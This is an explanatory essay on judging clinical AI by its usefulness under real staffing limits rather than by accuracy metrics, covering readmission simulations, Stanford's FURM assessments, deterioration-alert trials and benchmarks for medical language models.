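In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (2021), Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a reversal in real patient records. Their simulation was independent of Shah's group and used 19,331 surgical admissions from 2017 and 2018, of which 969 led to a readmission through the emergency department within 30 days.

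On each clinic day in the simulation, a clinician sees the eight patients with the highest predicted risk. *Beyond predictive metrics*, an informal account of the method, illustrates the procedure with a clinician who sees two patients a day and skips anyone already selected. The main result is the number of patients seen who did later come back, which Mišić and colleagues call readmissions anticipated. They compared two established scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, with two of their own models, one of which uses laboratory results:

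| Model | AUROC | When staff can use it | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model with lab results | 0.854 | from a day after surgery | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| LACE | 0.737 | day of discharge | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| Own model without lab results | 0.728 | from the end of surgery | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | day of discharge | 86 | 173 | 437 |

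LACE has a slightly higher AUROC than the model without lab results, but a clinician who works only on Mondays anticipates 91 readmissions with LACE and 155 with the other model. Staff can calculate LACE only on the day a patient leaves, so the clinician never sees patients who leave on any other day, and fills some of the slots with low-risk patients who are going home that Monday. With the other model, the clinician can choose from everyone who has had surgery and is still in the hospital.

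Ordinary net benefit doesn't reveal the problem either, because it assumes that staff can act on every flag whenever it appears. At a 10% threshold, it is 0.0050 for LACE and 0.0053 for the model without lab results, a difference well within the margin of error.

The size of the reversal depends on Mišić and colleagues' assumption that seeing a patient prevents 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise have happened, whenever the visit takes place. A visit the day after surgery might do less good than one on the day of discharge, when the patient is about to manage alone. On the Monday schedule, LACE would catch up only if the earlier visits were more than about 40% less effective. On the five-day schedule, a drop of about 10% would be enough.

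The number of clinic days worth paying for also depends on the assumption that visits prevent 10% of readmissions. At that rate, the hospital saves about $302,000 over the simulated period using the lab-based model with Monday visits, $469,000 with two days a week and $524,000 with five, after paying the clinician. If visits prevented only 5% of readmissions, it would save about $162,000 with two days a week but $35,000 with five. Using LACE, it would lose about $123,000 on the five-day schedule. Extra clinic days let staff act on more flags, but they can cost more than they save when the intervention is weak.

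### Accuracy matters more when staff are scarce

The UCLA results also complicate Shah's argument. If the clinician visits patients only on Mondays, the lab-based model anticipates 2.8 times as many readmissions as LACE. If the clinician visits from Monday to Friday, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and if the clinician could see everyone, the choice of model would make no difference. A staff shortage lowers the total benefit of any model, but it makes choosing the right patients more important. So a hospital with few slots has good reason to care about accuracy, at least among the patients ranked at highest risk.

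Ferzana (2026) makes a similar argument in *Beyond Accuracy* and adds that how resources are allocated matters even when accuracy is fixed. The paper simulates an emergency department with 500 invented patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. Every allocation rule that uses predictions uses the same model, which has an AUROC of 0.85. One rule gives resources to patients above a risk threshold until the resources run out. Another gives each resource to the patients who would gain most from it, measured by the expected reduction in their risk of deterioration multiplied by a severity weight. Over 100 runs, the second rule achieved 18–25% more total utility than the threshold rule and 45–60% more than random allocation. Its advantage grew as resources became scarcer.

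Ferzana describes the experiment as a conceptual demonstration, and the percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The winning rule selects patients by almost the same quantity that the simulation uses to score the outcome. A real hospital would instead have to estimate how much a bed or a scan helps each patient, which is harder than estimating risk. Ferzana also doesn't say in what order the threshold rule takes patients. If it takes them in no particular order, just sorting them by risk might produce part of the gain.

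The numbers are also hard to interpret because the scoring subtracts a penalty for patients who go without, and the paper doesn't report its size. If two rules produce 100 and 110 units of benefit, the second is 10% better, but subtracting a penalty of 50 from both makes it 20% better. The general result is easier to accept than the numbers, because the patients at highest risk are not always the ones who would gain most, as in the radiotherapy example.

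## How the argument was received, applied and tested

One of the OHDSI members who welcomed Shah's 2019 article thought it undersold decision curves, which the network's prediction software already produced. In the forum thread *A thoughtful perspective piece on how to improving the clinical utility*, this member also asked for standard ways of finding out from patients or doctors which thresholds to use.

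### A measure of actionability

In *Making machine learning matter to clinicians* (2023), Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues cite Shah's article when they complain that the usual metrics don't reflect how a model would help a doctor decide. They call net benefit the best single measure of clinical utility, but it is meant for nearly finished models. For earlier stages, when a team may be choosing among hundreds of versions, they propose measuring how much a model reduces a clinician's uncertainty.

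They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible diagnoses, where p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A model's actionability is the clinician's entropy minus the model's, averaged over patients. The same calculation works for treatments, using the probabilities of the patient's possible future states.

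Suppose a doctor assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four possible causes of a fever. The entropy is 1.85 bits. A model that assigns 85% to one cause and 5% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.85 bits. Its actionability for this patient is the difference, 1 bit.

It would still be 1 bit if the 85% were on the wrong diagnosis. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a good score may be "confidently wrong", and that a useful screening model can increase uncertainty. For example, a model that rightly raises the estimate of a patient's risk of a rare disease from 2% to 30% raises the entropy from 0.14 to 0.88 bits. A developer who insisted on lower entropy would reject many models that find undiagnosed disease, which are among Shah's favorite examples. The measure may help with a long list of competing diagnoses, but it reflects consequences less than its name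 implies.

### A principle for health AI

The Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidelines with clinicians, developers, regulators and patient advocates, has made usefulness one of its five principles. The others are fairness, safety, transparency, and security and privacy. Salwei, Morse and colleagues explain in *Bridging the Gap*, a February 2026 editorial, that a useful AI system must bring a tangible benefit to health care and be valid, reliable and usable. They recommend deciding early what the recipient of a prediction should do with it, and simulating the benefit under limits on staff capacity. When the coalition surveyed its community, respondents rated integration into workflow the most important issue across a system's life.

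Shah co-wrote the editorial, so it shows that his ideas have spread but is not an independent endorsement of them. Guidelines also don't show what researchers do in practice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, the review that found few reports of net benefit in cardiac surgery, tabulates six representative studies. All six reported AUC, but only two reported a decision curve and only two reported calibration. The studies date from 2020 to 2023 and the reviewers chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence about the newest work.

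### How Stanford chooses its tools

Stanford Health Care has turned the argument into a procedure. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe an assessment of whether a proposed tool is a "fair, useful and reliable AI model", or FURM. Shah is the senior author. The assessment has three stages:

1. **What and why.** The team defines the problem and draws the workflow. It then simulates the tool's usefulness with APLUS, projects the costs and savings, and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical concerns.
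2. **How.** The team works out how to train or install the model, who will own it and pay for it, and how staff will learn to use it.
3. **Impact.** The team plans how to measure the tool's effects after deployment and how to monitor it.

A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reviews the reports and recommends which tools should advance. By the time Callahan and colleagues wrote, six tools had been through the first stage and two had gone ahead:

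| Tool | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral artery disease | about 1,400 | pays for itself | went ahead |
| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | pays for itself | went ahead |
| Estimating coronary artery calcium from existing CT scans | about 5,800 | pays for itself | did not go ahead, no reason given |
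| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | needs outside money | did not go ahead: full-time nurses too costly for so few patients |
| Screening for a type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | needs outside money | did not go ahead: too few patients for the cost |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | needs outside money | did not go ahead: errors too costly relative to the benefits |

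The published reasons mostly concern money and the number of patients. None is a low AUROC, which fits Shah's argument. But the summary of the six assessments doesn't report any simulated benefit to patients, so outsiders can't tell how much the simulations influenced the choices. One of the two successful tools is for documentation and coding, which can be worthwhile for a hospital without making anyone healthier, and the ethics review warned that it could raise patients' own bills.

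FURM had also covered only part of the AI at Stanford. In his 2024 talk *Shaping the Responsible Adoption of AI in Healthcare*, Shah showed a slide putting the number of vendor applications using AI in production at more than 30. Most had probably not been through the full FURM process, although Stanford now requires an assessment for every new system.

### What a simulation has to assume

Researchers elsewhere have started to adopt the method. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol from three other US universities, concerns a connective tissue disorder that takes 22.1 years on average to diagnose. The researchers plan to use APLUS to estimate how much of that delay a screening model could remove, given the number of appointments at the specialty clinic. They will count each correctly flagged patient as a gain proportional to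 the years of delay avoided, and each wrongly flagged patient as a loss equal to one unnecessary specialist visit. They expect an estimate by the second quarter of 2027.

This could show whether the clinic has room for the patients the model finds, but not whether an earlier diagnosis improves their health. The researchers have to supply a value for that benefit themselves.

Parsa and colleagues simulated screening at Stanford for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that doctors often miss. With the existing number of appointments, a screening tool reduced deaths only if its specificity was about 0.925 or higher, which means at most 75 false alarms per 1,000 people without the disease. With 50% more capacity, a specificity of 0.85 was enough, or 150 false alarms per 1,000.

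A hospital can use these results to work out how accurate a tool it needs, or how many appointments to add if it can't get one. But the reduction in deaths depends on the death rates assumed in the simulation. Parsa and colleagues assumed that about 5% of undiagnosed patients die of the disease each year, compared with 0.5% of those under treatment, so they were assuming that diagnosis and treatment prevent nine deaths in ten. If treatment prevented none, no screening tool would save anyone in the simulation, however accurate it was.

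Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto made a broader complaint in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that much of the research tests algorithms on past or highly controlled data, which leaves little evidence on whether patients do better. They suggest that research funding may reward novelty and performance metrics over rigorous evaluation of clinical impact. Shah would agree with most of this. But a simulated benefit is also an estimate made before anyone's care has changed, so their objection applies to his method too, though less strongly than to an AUROC alone.

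### What trials have found

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 65 randomized trials of prediction tools published between 2010 and October 2020. The trials tested traditional statistical models (37), machine learning (17) and deep learning (11). The tool produced a statistically significant improvement in the main outcome in 40 trials but not in the other 25 (38.5%). The tools were mostly quite accurate, with a median AUC of 0.81 among the 21 that had one reported during development.

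This is good evidence that a respectable AUC doesn't guarantee a benefit, but the 38.5% is hard to interpret. Half the trials had 435 participants or fewer, so some of the 25 may have been too small to detect a real effect. The positive results were often changes in doctors' decisions or behavior rather than in patients' health. Only 17 of the 65 trials had a low risk of bias. In an editorial on the review, *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact*, Marwaha and Kvedar (2022) concluded that the effect of deployed AI on patient outcomes "remains largely unknown".

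How staff use a prediction may explain some of the variation. *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, a 2021 review, describes a study in which automatic alerts that a hospital patient was deteriorating did not, on their own, shorten stays or reduce deaths. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), which Shah did not co-author, evaluated alerts at Stanford Hospital that came with a workflow.

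The software, the Epic Deterioration Index, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, it alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. The study covered 9,938 patients in four general medical units in 2021 and 2022.

Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the sharp cutoff for alerts rather than on randomization. A patient whose highest score was 64 should be much like one whose highest score was 66, except that only the second triggered an alert. They took the 963 patients within 7 points of the cutoff, fitted a line to the outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at 65.

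Patients just above the cutoff of 65 were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, be moved to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). There was no significant gap at the cutoff before the alerts went live, which makes it more likely that the intervention caused the difference. But the interval is wide, and it included zero when Gallo and colleagues used patients more than 9 points from the cutoff. The result also applies only to patients with scores close to 65.

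Deaths in hospital hardly differed, with an estimated fall of 0.4 percentage points and an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. The study was too small to rule out an important effect in either direction. This matters because staff partly decide when to call a rapid response team or move a patient to intensive care. A ward team that has just discussed a patient may see less need to call for help, so some of the drop in calls and transfers could reflect a change in habits rather than health.

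*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters, and the Epic index, the model used at Stanford, did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out without a computer. If the Stanford result is right, a mediocre model attached to a sensible workflow helped patients, which is roughly what one would expect from Shah's argument. But Gallo and colleagues tested the model, the alert and the meeting together, so they couldn't say which part helped, and a more accurate score might have done better with the same workflow.

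### Why simulate before measuring

Shah still wants outcomes measured after a simulation. His 2024 slides list the analysis of utility and workload before a prospective evaluation, which is meant to answer the question "Does the system have the impact we hoped?" In FURM's third stage, the team plans to run a model silently at first, checking its output on current patients without showing it to staff. In the "loud" deployment that follows, staff act on the output and the team measures patient outcomes where applicable, possibly with randomization. Salwei and colleagues likewise want hospitals to check their earlier estimates in a pilot, and say that randomized trials and quasi-experiments generally give less biased results than observational studies.

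The case for simulating first is largely practical. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one model into a workflow, and a hospital can't run a trial of every proposed tool. A simulation can also reveal a problem, such as a shortage of appointments, while the design is still easy to change.

This seems a good reply, but it supports some uses of simulation better than others. If a tool does little good even when the simulated treatment works perfectly, the hospital can drop it with some confidence. A promising result is much less reliable, because it may depend on an effect that nobody has measured. Rejections can also be wrong, and they are harder to correct because nobody collects outcomes for a tool that is never deployed.

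A direct test would compare the benefit APLUS forecasts for a tool with the benefit patients then get. Gallo and colleagues evaluated an intervention but did not test a forecast. The two tools that passed FURM were still in planning and implementation when Callahan and colleagues described them.

### Language models

The method suits models that flag patients for a known action. It suits a large language model that drafts replies to patients less well, because the model doesn't flag anyone and its errors can range from a clumsy sentence to a wrong dose. In his slides, Shah describes the value of traditional models as "well-understood" and the value of newer ones as "unclear how to measure".

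His team ran into this when Stanford wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. Callahan and colleagues made only a partial assessment, focused on ethics, so that the project could move to a pilot. They say a usefulness estimate and financial projections "were not needed" but don't explain why. The team thus left out the part of FURM closest to the 2019 argument, though a pilot may well be the best way to find out whether drafts save doctors time.

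Most researchers have tested medical language models in ways even further from that argument. Bedi and colleagues reviewed these evaluations in JAMA and found that only 5% used real patient records, while 64% concentrated on licensing exams and diagnostic tasks, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). Models already score about 99% on one standard set of exam questions. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, says such questions don't indicate how well even real doctors perform. She thinks researchers use them because they are easy to get.

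MedHELM is an attempt to do better, and Shah's lab hosts some of its code. Its developers listed 121 health care tasks, such as writing visit notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes, and had 29 clinicians review the list. They then tested nine models, all since superseded, on 37 benchmarks, 12 of them newly built from health records. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.85 out of 1 on clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration and workflow, a difference that an exam score would not have revealed.

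A jury of three language models graded free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. On 56 answers, the jury's grades agreed with clinicians' grades slightly more closely than the clinicians' grades agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was high. MedHELM did not systematically assess calibration, and it left testing models alongside human experts to later work.

MedAgentBench, from Jonathan Chen's group at Stanford, tests whether AI agents can retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe medications. Stanford HAI reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best model in the comparison, completed about 70% of the tasks. That model is now old, but even a score of 100% from a newer one would not show that it is useful, because an agent can correctly place an order for a test that does the patient no good.

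Both benchmarks measure accuracy, as Shah's 2019 argument defines it. They test whether a model does a realistic task well, which is more relevant than whether it can pass an exam, but they don't measure what happens when a hospital uses the output.

Suppose a model drafts 100 discharge notes and five contain a dangerous error. Writing a note from scratch takes a doctor ten minutes. If doctors spend three minutes checking each draft, they save 700 minutes and might catch four of the errors. If they come to trust the model and spend only one minute on each, they save 900 minutes but might catch only one error. The model's accuracy is 95% in both cases. Whether the model does more good than harm depends on how carefully doctors check its drafts, how many errors they would have made themselves, and what they do with the time they save.

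Benchmarks could still supply part of the answer. A hospital could test a model on the hospital's own notes and put the error rate into a simulation, along with the time doctors have for checking. APLUS uses the error rates of a prediction model in much the same way. The hospital would then have to measure how doctors behave, since they may check less carefully as they get used to the tool.

Evidence on outcomes is even scarcer for language models. In *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, Marcus reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found "very little evidence for LLMs benefiting patients or doctors for health outcomes", apart from help with administrative work. Marcus describes Topol as more optimistic than he is about AI in medicine.
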